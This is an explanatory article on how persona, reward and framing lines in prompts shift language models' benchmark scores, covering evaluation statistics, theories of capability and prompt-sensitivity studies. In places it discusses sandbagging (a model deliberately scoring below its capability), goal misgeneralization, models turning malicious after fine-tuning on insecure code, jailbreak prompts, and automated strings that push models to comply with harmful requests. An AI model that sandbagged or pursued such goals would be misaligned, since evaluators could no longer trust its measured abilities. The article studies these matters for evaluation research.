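# How personas, incentives and task framing in prompts change the measured performance of language models

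## The question and the terms it needs

A language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. People steer it with a prompt, the text it receives before it starts writing, and the prompt's wording can change how well the model does even when the task stays the same. Researchers study this by adding a line to ordinary test questions and comparing the scores. The line might cast the model as an expert, promise it money, say that somebody's job depends on the answer, or ask for a wrong answer. Users want to know which lines help. The results also bear on whether a model has one set of skills that it can apply equally well to any goal, or whether its skills are tied to particular roles and aims.

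Suppose a model gets a chemistry question with four possible answers, of which C is right. It picks B when given the question alone, but C when the prompt begins with "You are an expert chemist" or promises a $200 tip. It picks A when asked to answer wrongly.

The model may have been able to work out C all along and needed only the extra prompting. Or B and C may have been almost equally likely, in which case any extra words could have changed the answer, and a second run of the plain prompt might have produced C as well. The answer A is just as hard to interpret. The model may have identified C and avoided it, or it may have picked a letter at random, which misses the right answer three times in four. One question can't distinguish between these explanations, but hundreds might, given some statistics and a clear idea of what a test score measures.

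### Models, prompts and benchmarks

Developers train a language model in two broad stages, pre-training and post-training. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), they first feed the model a very large and varied body of data, which gives it wide general knowledge and produces a "base model". Post-training then refines the base model, partly by showing it good examples and partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), distinguishes the stages by what each one trains. Pre-training teaches the model to compress the information in text, and its standard metric, the loss, measures how well the raw model does this. Reinforcement learning teaches the model to solve science problems, write code and behave as a helpful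 assistant.

Pre-training text comes from experts, students, bluffers and people making jokes, so a model that predicts it well has to predict their mistakes too. Post-training on problems with checkable answers favours the correct answer whoever seems to be speaking. A prompt line such as "You are an expert chemist" might therefore direct a fixed skill, change which sort of writer the model imitates, or just disturb the output as any stray wording could.

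Many systems split the prompt into a system prompt, in which the developer or experimenter sets out the model's role and rules, and the user's message, which follows it. A persona prompt is an instruction in either part that tells the model who it is. An incentive prompt promises a reward, threatens a penalty or states that much depends on the answer. Task framing is the way a prompt describes or formats a task while the task's content stays the same. Experimenters compare the model's score under each of these with a baseline, its score on the same questions without the added text. Many recent models write out intermediate reasoning, a "chain of thought", before they answer, so a prompt could affect how much they reason as well as what they answer.

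The questions usually come from a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. GPQA Diamond, for instance, consists of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, and the score is the share that the model gets right.

### Capability and measured performance

Measured performance is the score a model gets on a given test with a given prompt. Capability is what the model can do under suitable conditions, whether or not it does it in that test. The distinction is familiar in people, since a good pianist may play badly with cold hands, but it is hard to make precise for a neural network. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) offer a definition they call provisional, which is that a model is capable of a task in some setting if a developer can quickly tune it to do the task well there, compared with teaching it the task from scratch. Quick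 tuning includes finding a better prompt as well as a little extra training.

Under this definition, capability is whatever some prompt or light training could bring out, so switching prompts cannot change it. The request to fail in the chemistry example lowers the score but leaves the capability where it was. Experiments can still test whether the skill is equally available for every goal and in every role, or whether some prompts bring it out much more easily than others.

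A high score suggests that a model has a capability, provided it has not simply memorised the test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists this problem, known as data contamination, among the reasons why benchmark results are a weaker guide to real use than they appear. A low score is weaker evidence that the capability is absent, since a better prompt might have raised it. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that evaluations fundamentally cannot establish an upper bound on what a system can do, because later training, added tools or new ways of interacting with it may let it succeed where it previously failed.

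One experiment tried to put a number on the gap between capability and performance. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, asked models to build the tallest possible two-block tower in a simulated world. The models could measure each block as often as they liked, but every measurement was noisy, so a good estimate took several. In a separate test the only job was to estimate one block's height. The researchers recorded the errors there and simulated a builder that made errors of the same size and then always stacked the two blocks that looked tallest. That gave them the result to expect from a model that fully used its measuring skill. They defined goal-directedness as

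$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{\text{actual result} - \text{random result}}{\text{result with full use of the skill} - \text{random result}}$$

where each result is an average over many runs. If random stacking gives 15 cm, full use of the skill would give 17 cm and the model's towers average 16 cm, GD is 0.5. A value of 1 means that the model did everything its skill allowed, 0 means that it did no better than chance, and a negative value means that it did worse than chance.

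Most of the eight models, all from early 2025 or before, scored below 1 on at least some tasks. All eight took fewer measurements per block when measuring was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then continued without taking any more. An encouraging line in the system prompt, tested on one model, closed only part of the gap.

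Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their measure assumes the short test draws out the model's full skill. They add that developers may have trained models to keep their answers short, which would compete with the goal of measuring carefully. Even so, the experiment makes it hard to treat a score as a direct measure of skill, even on a task where nobody asked the model to hold back.

### Is skill neutral between goals?

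The usual way of thinking about such results can be called the shared-skill account. On this view, a model has a single body of skill that serves any goal equally well, and the prompt only sets the goal. The model would use the same knowledge to choose C when asked for the right answer and to avoid C when asked for a wrong one.

The shared-skill account resembles the orthogonality thesis, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2012 claim that, in theory, an agent of any level of intelligence could pursue any goal, however trivial or bizarre. But the thesis is about which agents are possible, so it could be true even if the shared-skill account is wrong about how actual language models work. Perhaps someone could build an AI that excels at chemistry and has any goal, while today's models do their best chemistry only in the role of a chemist.

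Some reject the separation altogether. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that knowledge and values evolved together in living things, both serving survival and growth, so that what an organism learns depends on what it needs. This is plausible for organisms but carries over less directly to a language model, which acquires most of its knowledge by predicting text that people wrote and has no needs to shape what it learns from that text. The argument applies better to post-training, where a model does learn skills while being rewarded for particular ends. A network trained this way might contain a general problem-solver with a replaceable goal, or it might contain a collection of habits, each tied to the circumstances in which training produced it, with no clear boundary between skills and goals.

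Researchers in AI safety care about this because of a failure called goal misgeneralization, in which a trained system keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. Shah and colleagues illustrate it with an agent trained in a simulated 3D world to visit coloured spheres in a particular order. During training, an expert bot visited the spheres in the correct order, and the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers swapped in a bot that took a wrong order, the agent followed that one just as skilfully, steering around obstacles but repeatedly collecting penalties that it could observe. When they instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which is a loss of competence rather than goal misgeneralization.

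The same paper describes a case where a prompt alone produced the failure. The team gave Gopher, a large language model, ten worked examples in which a computer asks the user for the two unknowns in a simple sum and then evaluates it. They then posed sums with no unknowns. Given 6 + 2, the model asked what 6 was, and it answered 8 after the user supplied the value. The model could add, but it had learned from the examples to ask at least one question first, even though the prompt also told it to give the value once all the variables were known.

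If skill can generally be separated from goals this easily, ordinary tests of skill give little warning of a bad goal, because a system that had learned to pursue the wrong thing would still score well. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) suggests that such a system might be more dangerous than an incompetent one, since it can use its abilities to reach arbitrarily bad outcomes. Making it more capable may not help. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes an agent that plans with a model of the world and a biased estimate of what is rewarding. Improving its model of the world makes it plan more competently towards the wrong goal. If skill instead depended on the goals it was learned for, a change of goal might reduce performance, and the drop would be visible.

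These demonstrations show that the split can happen, but not that it is normal in large language models. An agent that follows a bot between spheres is very different from one that answers chemistry questions. Prompt experiments test this more directly because they vary the stated goal or role while keeping the model the same.

### How large a change counts

A benchmark score is an estimate. The questions are a sample of those that could have been asked, and another sample would give a somewhat different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the standard way to express this. When each answer is simply right or wrong, a model that gets a share $p$ of $n$ independent questions right has a standard error of

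$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The standard error is the typical distance between the measured score and the score the model would get on an endless supply of similar questions. The measured score lies within two standard errors of that true score about 95% of the time.

At a score of 70%, the standard error is about 9 points for 24 questions and about 1.5 points for 1,000. A persona prompt that raises the score on 24 questions from 70% to 79% has changed it by about one standard error, even ignoring the uncertainty in the second score. These figures also assume that the questions are independent. Ten rewordings of each of 24 questions are not 240 independent questions, and Miller found that allowing for related questions tripled the standard error on one reading benchmark. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Messing,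 which found that the standard errors in typical evaluations are 40 to 60% too small.

Prompt studies can ask a model the same questions under two prompts, which is a large advantage. Most of the noise in a score comes from some questions being harder than others, and a hard question tends to be hard under either prompt. Subtracting the two results question by question removes much of that noise.

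Suppose a model answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly at baseline and 720 with an expert persona. If the two runs are treated as separate tests, the 2-point difference has a standard error of about 2 points and could easily be due to chance. Comparing the runs question by question, which is called pairing, can reduce that error. If 40 answers went from wrong to right, 20 went from right to wrong and the other 940 kept the same mark, the standard error falls to about 0.8 points, and chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Asking each question several times and averaging the results reduces the error further. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) finds that pairing and averaging together allow a controlled experiment to detect differences several times smaller.

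The paired record also shows changes that cancel out in the average. If 60 answers had improved and 60 had got worse, the score would have stayed at 70% even though 120 answers changed. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in *Prompt Engineering is Complicated and Contingent*, when they compared a polite request ("Please answer the following question") with a command ("I order you to answer the following question"). They put each GPQA Diamond question to OpenAI's GPT-4o 100 times in each form. The share of correct answers on single questions moved by as much as 60 points, in either direction, but the differences almost entirely balanced out over the whole set. With 100 repeats per form, chance alone would typically move one question by 7 points at most, so the largest shifts were real.

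Some answers change even when the prompt stays the same, because models usually generate text with some randomness. According to *evalci* (2026), a paper on a software library for such comparisons, two runs of one model can differ by more than the reported gap between two different models. A careful researcher therefore runs the baseline twice and counts how many answers change. If 110 of the 1,000 answers change between the baseline runs, the 120 that changed with the persona are hardly evidence that the persona had an effect.

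## Theories of how a prompt could change what a model can do

Statistics can establish that a prompt changed a score, but not why. A model that scores lower when it plays a beginner may have lost access to its knowledge, or it may be accurately imitating a beginner, which is a different task from the one the test is meant to measure. Distinguishing between these explanations requires a way to tell whether a model is attempting the intended task.

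### Capability as success when trying

Philosophers have long explained human abilities in terms of trying. Roughly, a person can swim across a river if she would get across were she to try. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin adapt this idea to machine learning. Under their conditional analysis of model abilities, a model can do something if it would reliably succeed were it to "try".

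They reach it by rejecting a simpler definition that they think most practitioners use. By that definition, a model can do a task if it reliably does it under some set of conditions, such as a particular prompt and way of sampling answers. This definition is too broad. For example, if a user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question is, and then asks for 23 + 34, the model gives the right sum without showing that it can add. The same problem arises on a larger scale when a model has memorised a benchmark.

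Harding and Sharadin count an output as an attempt at a task if aiming at that task best explains the output, which requires less than a mental act of trying. In the behavioural test they suggest, the output should change when the evaluator alters something that matters to the task, and stay the same when the alteration doesn't matter. A model that is adding changes its answer when 23 becomes 24, but not when "+" becomes "plus". A model that is repeating 57 gives that answer even when 23 becomes 24. An attempt can be unsuccessful, so a model that always fails to carry the one is still trying to add.

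An evaluator following this approach runs many questions under several sets of conditions, throws away the outputs that are not attempts, and checks how often the remaining ones succeed. If the success rate is high under any one set of conditions, the model has the capability. (Harding and Sharadin add that the result means less if the model attempted only a narrow range of questions.)

They don't put it as a formula, but their distinction splits a test score into parts:

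$$\text{score} = t\,s + (1-t)\,u$$

Here $t$ is the share of questions the model attempts, $s$ is the share of those it gets right, and $u$ is the share of the others it gets right by chance. Suppose a model attempts 80% of the questions on a four-option chemistry test, gets 90% of those right and picks the right letter on a quarter of the rest. It scores 77%. A prompt that made it attempt every question would raise the score to 90% without improving its knowledge of chemistry.

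Harding and Sharadin sort familiar techniques by whether they change $t$ or $s$. Worked examples in the prompt mostly get the model to attempt the intended task instead of some other one, which raises $t$. Chain-of-thought prompting raises $s$. Post-training a model to refuse harmful requests makes it attempt them less often, but for most capabilities the model would still succeed if it tried.

Suppose a model is told to answer the chemistry question wrongly and picks A. To test whether it was aiming for a wrong answer, an evaluator could edit this question and several hundred others so that the model's original answer to each becomes correct. A model that aims to be wrong will change its answer nearly every time, while one that was only guessing will pick the newly correct answer about a quarter of the time. If the model does change its answer nearly every time, its outputs are not attempts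 at a correct answer, so the conditional analysis discards them and the low score does not count against the capability. The score is actually evidence for the capability, since a model can't reliably avoid correct answers without somehow identifying them.

It is harder to tell what a model is aiming at when it plays a beginner. It aims to write what a beginner would, which on easy questions is also the right answer. An evaluator would need questions on which beginners share a misconception, because the two aims lead to different answers only on those. Harding and Sharadin accept that a model's behaviour may not show what it is aiming at, and that an evaluator may have to examine its internal workings. Their test is also hard to apply to a task such as translation, where almost any rewording matters.

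The conditional analysis has trouble with a model that never tries. If post-training left no prompt that could get a model to attempt hate speech, one would want to say that the model had lost the ability, even though it might still be true that it would succeed if it tried. For the human version of this problem, Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan (2016) propose in *Agentive Modals* that a person has an ability if some action is practically available to her that would bring about the result if she tried it. Harding and Sharadin say they could adopt this proposal, and they would measure how available an action is to a language model by the probability that the model writes text that carries it out. Kittle (2023) disputes the proposal in *The Conditional Analysis of the Agentive Modals*, and philosophers have not agreed on any version of the conditional analysis.

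For prompt studies, the repair makes capability a matter of degree, since a skill that appears under only one odd prompt is less available than one that appears under most prompts. Abilities also vary in how often they fail. *Graded Abilities and Action Fragility* (Storrs-Fox, 2023) examines perhaps the most natural measure of this, the share of tries that fail, which is $1-s$ in the formula above.

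*Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines capability as a model's stable pattern of performance across groups of similar test conditions. If the persona is one of those conditions, a model could have a lower chemistry capability as a poet than as a chemist. So the claim that a persona "changes what the model can do" may be true on this definition but false on the conditional analysis, even with the same data.

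### Language models as simulators of writers

The conditional analysis leaves open what a language model tries to do by default. One idea is that the model tries to continue the text as its likely writer would.

In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) tested this on a made-up encyclopedia. A third of its articles came from authors who believed one set of statements, a third from authors who believed a different set, and a third from authors who believed both sets, contradictions included. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 articles, each with ten statements and a single author, without labelling the author's type. The articles the network then wrote contradicted one another but mostly made sense individually, and about a third fitted each type of author.

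Andreas then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier whose input is a network's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text). Partway through an article, the probe identified the author's type with 98% accuracy. Setting the network's internal state to the average for one type of author made it write that author's statements 89% of the time. The network had learned to distinguish the types of author because this helped it predict the next statement.

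Andreas also gives an example from a version of GPT-3, in which a character called Pat watches someone drop a bowling ball and a leaf in a vacuum chamber. When the prompt made Pat a physicist, the model wrote that Pat expects them to fall at the same rate. When the prompt said Pat had never seen the demonstration, the model wrote that Pat expects the ball to land first, then explained why Pat was wrong. The model attributed a false belief to Pat even though it could produce the correct physics.

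A writer known as janus called such systems simulators. *Janus Simulators*, an essay on that idea, describes a model that gave a smarter answer when the user asked it to complete a text in which a smart AI answers the question. According to the essay, the model had at first only been continuing a text about the question, not trying to answer it. In the terms of the conditional analysis, the new prompt raised $t$.

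Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, tested whether naming a more truthful agent in the prompt makes a model more accurate. They invented an arithmetic in which each operator had a true and a false meaning, so the same symbol applied to 3 and 2 could give 5 or 1. Truthful agents used the true meaning at least 80% of the time and untruthful ones at most 20%. A small model trained on these agents' equations gave the true result a higher probability when the prompt named a more truthful agent. The effect depended on truthful agents being truthful across all operators. When each agent was truthful about different operators, the results varied widely.

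Joshi and colleagues also fine-tuned Alpaca, an early chatbot model, on truthful answers to questions about common misconceptions. Its truthfulness on unrelated questions from the same benchmark rose from 39% to 74%, while training on false answers cut it to 10%. Training on ordinary trivia did not help. This suggests that the model has something like a general setting for truthfulness, but Joshi and colleagues point out that "no" is often the right answer on this benchmark, so a model could score higher by learning to say no. On a second set of misconceptions, training on truthful answers raised truthfulness by only 5 points, which is within the margin of error, although training on false answers still lowered it by more than 20 points.

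### The persona selection model

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) apply these ideas to current AI assistants in *The Persona Selection Model*. They work at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and they credit the basic idea to Andreas, janus and several others.

On their view, pre-training teaches a language model to simulate many personas, including real people, fictional characters and AI systems. Post-training then refines one of them, the Assistant, which is the character that replies to the user. They describe this as updating on evidence. Pre-training leaves the model with a range of hypotheses about what the Assistant is like, and each post-training example strengthens the hypotheses that predict the Assistant's response and weakens the others. The result is still a range of possible Assistants. The text of a conversation can shift that range further, which is how a persona prompt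 would work.

Much of the evidence Marks and colleagues cite comes from models whose behaviour changed broadly after training on a narrow task. For instance, fine-tuning a model to write insecure code can lead it to express a desire to harm people. They explain this by saying that the training data look like the work of a malicious character. The broad change doesn't happen if the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code, because writing it on request is no sign of malice. A model trained to use archaic names for birds may also start to answer as if it were the 19th century, saying that the United States has 38 states.

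These are mostly explanations after the fact. Most people who write insecure code are careless rather than malicious, so if the fine-tuned model had stayed harmless, a supporter of the theory might have explained that too. The bird-name result is harder to dismiss this way, but predictions made in advance would be more convincing.

Marks and colleagues write mainly about personality, preferences and goals. They don't predict that an expert persona will raise a benchmark score or that a novice persona will lower it. To infer this from their model, one must also assume that competence is one of the traits a prompt can shift, and that simulating a less competent character produces worse answers.

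Some of their examples come close to it. They say a pre-trained model may be able to write high-quality code but often won't, because high-quality code is not always the most probable continuation. They also mention that Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes expressed panic while playing Pokémon, and its reasoning seemed to get worse when it did. If a threat in a prompt brought out a panicked character, the threat might lower the model's score instead of raising it.

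The most useful example for interpreting low scores involves two imaginary personas: Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train a model to answer knowledgeably but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to play a version of Alice who lies, or to switch to Bob, who really doesn't know, whenever the Olympics come up. The replies might be identical, but only the lying Alice is clearly sandbagging, which means deliberately scoring below one's capability.

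Personas cannot explain every mistake. If a character in a story says that water boils at 50°C, the author may have wanted the character to be wrong, or may not have known better. Marks and colleagues think that when an assistant miscounts the letters in "strawberry", the mistake comes from a limit of the underlying model, which corresponds to the author. A persona prompt might therefore make a character less competent than the model, but calling the character a genius won't give it knowledge the model lacks.

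#### How complete is it?

Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour the Assistant persona explains. At one extreme, the network is like an operating system running a simulation, and only the characters inside it have goals. At the other, the network is a "shoggoth", an alien creature with its own goals that wears the Assistant as a mask. An intermediate possibility is a simple "router" that learns which persona to use. It might keep switching to whichever persona holds the user's attention, even if none of the personas wants that.

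Evidence on whether post-trained models contain a hidden agent with stable goals is mixed. Outside the usual chat format, these models mostly continue text as base models do, which makes such an agent less likely. For example, when Claude Opus 4.6 was given a bare request for a poem about cats, it treated the request as part of a computer file and completed the file. But in another test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to continue a user's message saying that a coin flip would decide between a dice problem and a request to help poison a city's water supply. It made the coin land on the dice problem's side 88% of the time and on the other side 1% of the time. Across many versions of the test, the pre-trained model behind it typically gave each side about 50%. Post-training had therefore also changed how the model continued the user's text, not only how it wrote the Assistant's.

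How much skill post-training adds also matters. The persona selection model allows for post-training to add new capabilities. For example, no person in the pre-training data knew Anthropic's format for calling software tools, so the language model had to learn that the Assistant knows it. Marks and colleagues expect that much more post-training would create more room for behaviour that no persona explains, but they did not find that the persona selection model became a worse guide during 2025, when post-training grew substantially.

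### Three accounts of a changed score

The shared-skill account holds that a model uses the same body of skill whatever its goal. One good argument for it is that a network would waste much of its capacity if it had to learn multiplication separately for the roles of accountant, student and cheat. Many roles also draw on the same facts. A liar needs to know the truth to avoid it, and a teacher who writes plausible wrong options for an exam has to know which option is right. The account is compatible with the prompt affecting how much effort the model makes.

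This predicts a specific score for a model that is asked to fail. Suppose the model knows the answers to 60% of four-option questions and guesses the rest. When it tries to be right, it scores 60% plus a quarter of the remaining 40%, which is 70%. When it tries to be wrong, it avoids every answer it knows and guesses on the other questions, so it scores 10%. That would be a below-chance score, so far under the 25% expected from guessing that the model must have recognised right answers and avoided them.

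According to the simulated-writer account, the model infers what kind of writer or character is speaking and performs at that character's level. The best support for this account is the pre-training objective, since predicting a writer's mistakes requires some estimate of the writer's skill. Models trained on chess games do estimate the players' skill. Under this account, a model can know the right answer and still give a wrong one because the inferred writer would.

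One can write this as a mixture. Let $w$ stand for a type of writer and $a_w$ for that type's accuracy on the test:

$$\text{accuracy} = \sum_{w} P(w \mid \text{prompt}) \times a_w$$

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that every writer is either an expert, who gets 90% of questions right, or a novice, who gets 40% right. If a plain prompt leads the model to assign a 70% probability that an expert is writing, its accuracy is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.75. If an expert persona raises that probability to 90%, accuracy rises to 0.85.

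A post-trained assistant may already start at 98% experts, with an accuracy of 0.89. Even a perfect expert persona could raise its accuracy by only 0.01. On a test of 1,000 questions, that is about one standard error, and a study that did not compare the answers question by question would probably miss it. A novice persona can have a much larger effect. If it cuts the share of experts to 20%, accuracy falls to 0.50. Finding that an expert persona has no effect on a modern assistant is therefore weak evidence against the simulated-writer account. Tests on base models, or with novice personas, are more informative.

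The effect of a cue on accuracy depends less on the cue's strength than on the share of experts the model starts with. A cue that raises this share from 70% to 90% multiplies the odds of an expert by almost four. The same cue would raise a share of 98% to about 99.5%, which adds less than one point of accuracy.

The mixture formula is a simplification. It assumes that the model samples its answers in proportion to their probabilities. If the model always gives the most probable answer instead, a moderate shift in the mixture may change none of its answers, or may change many at once where the top options were nearly tied. The model could also outscore every individual writer if the writers' mistakes are spread over different wrong options. A model also doesn't settle on a writer at the start. Andreas notes that each new word adds information about the speaker, so a careful first step in a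 chain of thought could make an expert more likely, and an early mistake could make one less likely.

A mixture of experts and novices with these accuracies also can't produce a score below 40%. To explain a score of 10%, the simulated-writer account has to add a character who knows the answers and deliberately gives wrong ones. Such a character is ordinary, but adding it brings the account close to the shared-skill view, because the character uses the same knowledge as the expert for the opposite goal.

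The surface-cue account explains changes in score without appealing to goals or characters. On this account, scores move because some answers are nearly tied, and any change to the input can flip which one the model gives. This would produce the large but mostly offsetting shifts that Meincke and colleagues found on single questions. Some changes in score may not involve the model's reasoning. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* points out that a single failure can come from unstable generation, ambiguous wording or a problem in extracting the answer. For example, a persona that makes a model wordier could lower its score just because the scoring program no longer finds the letter of the chosen answer.

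Marks and colleagues discuss an extreme case of a surface cue, in which researchers used an automated search to find near-gibberish strings that make models comply with harmful requests. A model is unlikely to take such a string as a sign of a more obliging character, and Marks and colleagues treat it as exploiting a bug in the underlying network. But most disturbances should push a multiple-choice score towards guessing, so a consistent score of 10%, below the guessing rate, would be very hard to explain as a reaction to incidental wording.

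### What each account predicts

The predictions below apply to the simplest form of each account. They assume a test where the plain prompt already makes it clear that the model should answer correctly.

| Change or measurement | Shared-skill account | Simulated-writer account | Surface-cue account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert persona | Little or no change, since the goal is the same | A gain if the model would otherwise imitate weaker writers; almost none if it already answers as an expert | Small shifts up or down that change when the persona is reworded |
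| Irrelevant details | No change | A change only if the detail suggests a more or less able writer | Shifts about as large as those from relevant details |
| Rewards and stakes | No change at full effort; a gain if the model was holding back effort | Depends on who usually writes after such an offer or threat; a panicked character may do worse | Shifts unrelated to the size or meaning of the reward |
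| Request to fail | A score well below chance wherever the model knows the answers | A novice's score, usually above chance, unless the model plays someone who is wrong on purpose | A drift towards guessing, but not far below it |
| Internal knowledge | A probe can read the right answer equally well under every prompt | A probe can read the writer's level; the right answer may fade when the writer is a novice | No stable internal sign of a goal or writer that explains the change in score |

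The accounts are compatible in their weaker forms. A model could have a single body of chemistry knowledge, use as much of it as its estimate of the writer suggests, and still change its answer because of an extra comma when two answers are almost equally likely. GPT-3's handling of Pat looks like a combination of the first two effects, since the narrator knew things the character did not. The mix may also depend on training. Base models are trained only to predict what writers will write, so the simulated-writer account should fit them best, while reinforcement learning on checkable problems should bring a model closer to the shared-skill account.

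The shared-skill and simulated-writer accounts differ mainly in what they predict happens to the expert's knowledge when a model plays a novice. If the knowledge is still active, it may appear in the answers, a failure known as competence leakage. If the model instead simulates ignorance throughout its computation, it should make a novice's mistakes, and a probe should have trouble finding the right answer anywhere in the activations.

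## Controlled tests of wording, format and test framing

If the surface-cue account is right, a stray space could change a score as much as an expert persona does. Anyone studying personas or rewards therefore needs to know how much scores change when an edit adds no relevant information. The size of that change depends heavily on the model, the kind of edit and how researchers mark the answers.

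### Spaces, greetings and tips

Salinas and Morstatter (2024), in *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts*, tested 24 versions of the prompts for 11 tasks, including spotting sarcasm, judging grammar and solving maths problems. Each version produced 11,000 answers. They ran the tests in December 2023 on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they call ChatGPT, and on three sizes of Llama 2, an open model from Meta. These models are long out of date, so the figures are not a guide to current systems.

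Asking ChatGPT to answer in a common data format (a Python list, JSON, XML, CSV or YAML) changed between 13% and 23% of its answers compared with a prompt that left the format open. Accuracy was 79.6% with no specified format, 78.6% with a Python list and 73.2% with CSV. Accuracy was also 73.2% with a setting that forces valid JSON, but almost all of that loss came from one task. Maths accuracy was 80% when the prompt only asked for JSON and 20% when the setting enforced it, while accuracy on each of the other ten tasks differed by no more than a percentage point. The maths prompt told the model to write out its reasoning before answering, and enforced JSON probably prevented it from doing so.

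For the smaller edits, the baseline was the Python list prompt.

| Edit | ChatGPT answers changed, of 11,000 | ChatGPT accuracy | Llama 2 7B accuracy | Llama 2 70B accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | – | 78.6% | 41.8% | 65.0% |
| Space at the start or end | 508–570 | 78.4–78.5% | – | – |
| "Hello" or "Howdy" at the start | 744–760 | 78.0% | 39.7–43.8% | 62.6–64.2% |
| "Thank you" at the end | 618 | 78.0% | 43.1% | 64.4% |
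| Question reworded as a command | 940 | 78.3% | 49.4% | 64.3% |
| Statement that the user won't tip | 704 | 78.0% | 35.3% | 63.1% |
| Tip of 1 dollar | 800 | 78.2% | 52.0% | 62.1% |
| Tip of 10 dollars | 842 | 78.3% | 52.6% | 61.0% |
| Tip of 100 dollars | 844 | 78.2% | 50.6% | 59.0% |
| Tip of 1,000 dollars | 827 | 78.1% | 47.8% | 56.9% |

Offering a tip changed more of ChatGPT's answers than adding a greeting did, but fewer than rewording the question as a command. None of the prompts with a tip offer scored as well as the prompt with an extra space. When Salinas and Morstatter stopped requiring answers in a Python list, the baseline prompt, the prompt refusing to tip and all four prompts offering a tip scored 80%.

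Some answers may have changed because of run-to-run variation rather than the edits. Salinas and Morstatter set the temperature, which controls how random the output is, to zero, but they did not run the unchanged prompt a second time. In tests by Meincke and colleagues, the newer GPT-4o still gave varying answers at temperature zero. The maths results also suggest run-to-run variation, because every edit in the table, from adding a space to offering a 1,000-dollar tip, changed a similar number of ChatGPT's 1,000 answers (between 165 and 205).

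The Llama results are harder to dismiss because the 70B model's accuracy fell further as the offered tip grew, and even the smallest tip lowered it more than any greeting did. The loss varied widely by task. Between the baseline and the largest tip, reading comprehension fell from 72% to 71% and maths from 37% to 36%, while accuracy at judging whether a tweet was for or against something fell from 54% to 29%. Just starting the prompt with "Hello." cut the tweet score to 40%. Guessing between two labels would score about 50%, so 29% probably reflects unusable answers or a lean towards one label rather than lost knowledge.

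The 7B model's gains have a similar explanation. They were largest on two-way choices where its baseline accuracy was below chance. For example, its accuracy at picking the more plausible cause or effect rose from 33% to 58% when the prompt offered a 10-dollar tip. The offer may only have made the model more likely to answer in the requested form.

Prompts designed to get round ChatGPT's safety rules reduced accuracy far more. Two of them cut it to 4% and 6%, mainly because the model refused about 90% of the questions. In the conditional analysis, these prompts lowered $t$, the share of questions the model attempted.

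### Pass marks and marking programs

Meincke and colleagues found that polite and commanding requests changed the results on individual questions but not the overall score. They also tested an instruction telling the model how to format its answer. They ran each of the 198 GPQA Diamond questions 100 times and tried three thresholds for passing a question: all 100 answers correct, at least 90, and at least 51.

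With the layout line, GPT-4o passed about 30% of the questions at the strictest mark and about 47% at the loosest. Removing the line lowered the pass rate by 8.6 points at the strictest mark, far more than chance would explain. The drop was 5.6 points at the 90% mark, which is borderline, and 1.5 points at the 51% mark, which is well within chance. The same answers can therefore show a clear effect of formatting or no detectable effect, depending on the pass mark.

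Under a strict pass mark, such as 100 correct answers in 100 tries, a small change in a model's reliability can greatly change its chance of passing. If a model gets a question right 95% of the time, it has less than a 1% chance of answering it correctly 100 times in a row. At 99.9%, the chance is about 90%. A prompt that made this difference would turn an almost certain fail into a likely pass while raising average accuracy on the question by only about 5 points.

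Meincke and colleagues also conclude that GPT-4o did not significantly beat random guessing at the strictest threshold, which requires 100 correct answers in 100 attempts at a question. But they compare it with a pass rate of 25%, which is the wrong baseline for most kinds of guessing. A model that guessed afresh on every attempt would essentially never pass. Only a model that picked one letter at random for each question and repeated it on every attempt would pass 25% of the questions.

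They made 18 comparisons between the unformatted, polite and commanding prompts, across two models and three pass marks. In the one significant result, GPT-4o mini did 6.6 points better at the 51% mark with "please" than with "I order you" (p = 0.006). If the comparisons were independent, chance would produce at least one result that extreme about 10% of the time.

The marking method can also create apparent effects. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models with 12 prompt templates each. One common marking method compares the probabilities a model assigns to the answer options and ignores its written reply. By this method, Google's Gemma 2 scored from 25% to 90% on a set of school science questions, depending on the template. When another language model judged whether the full replies were correct, the standard deviation of scores across templates fell from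 28 points to 0.5.

Individual answers were less stable than these totals. Hua and colleagues had people grade a sample of replies to questions from all six of their benchmarks. For 27% of the sampled questions, and 48% of those from GPQA Diamond, at least one of the 12 templates changed whether the reply was right.

*Format Sensitivity Index* (2026), which analyses 140,000 outputs from four models, likewise links much of the difference in accuracy between formats to whether a program could extract the answer. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (2026) guards against this by averaging every result over 24 randomly drawn templates and also reporting scores that accept a right answer in the wrong format. Human raters confirmed 98.1% of the answers that only the lenient scoring accepted.

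### Exam-style prompts and praise

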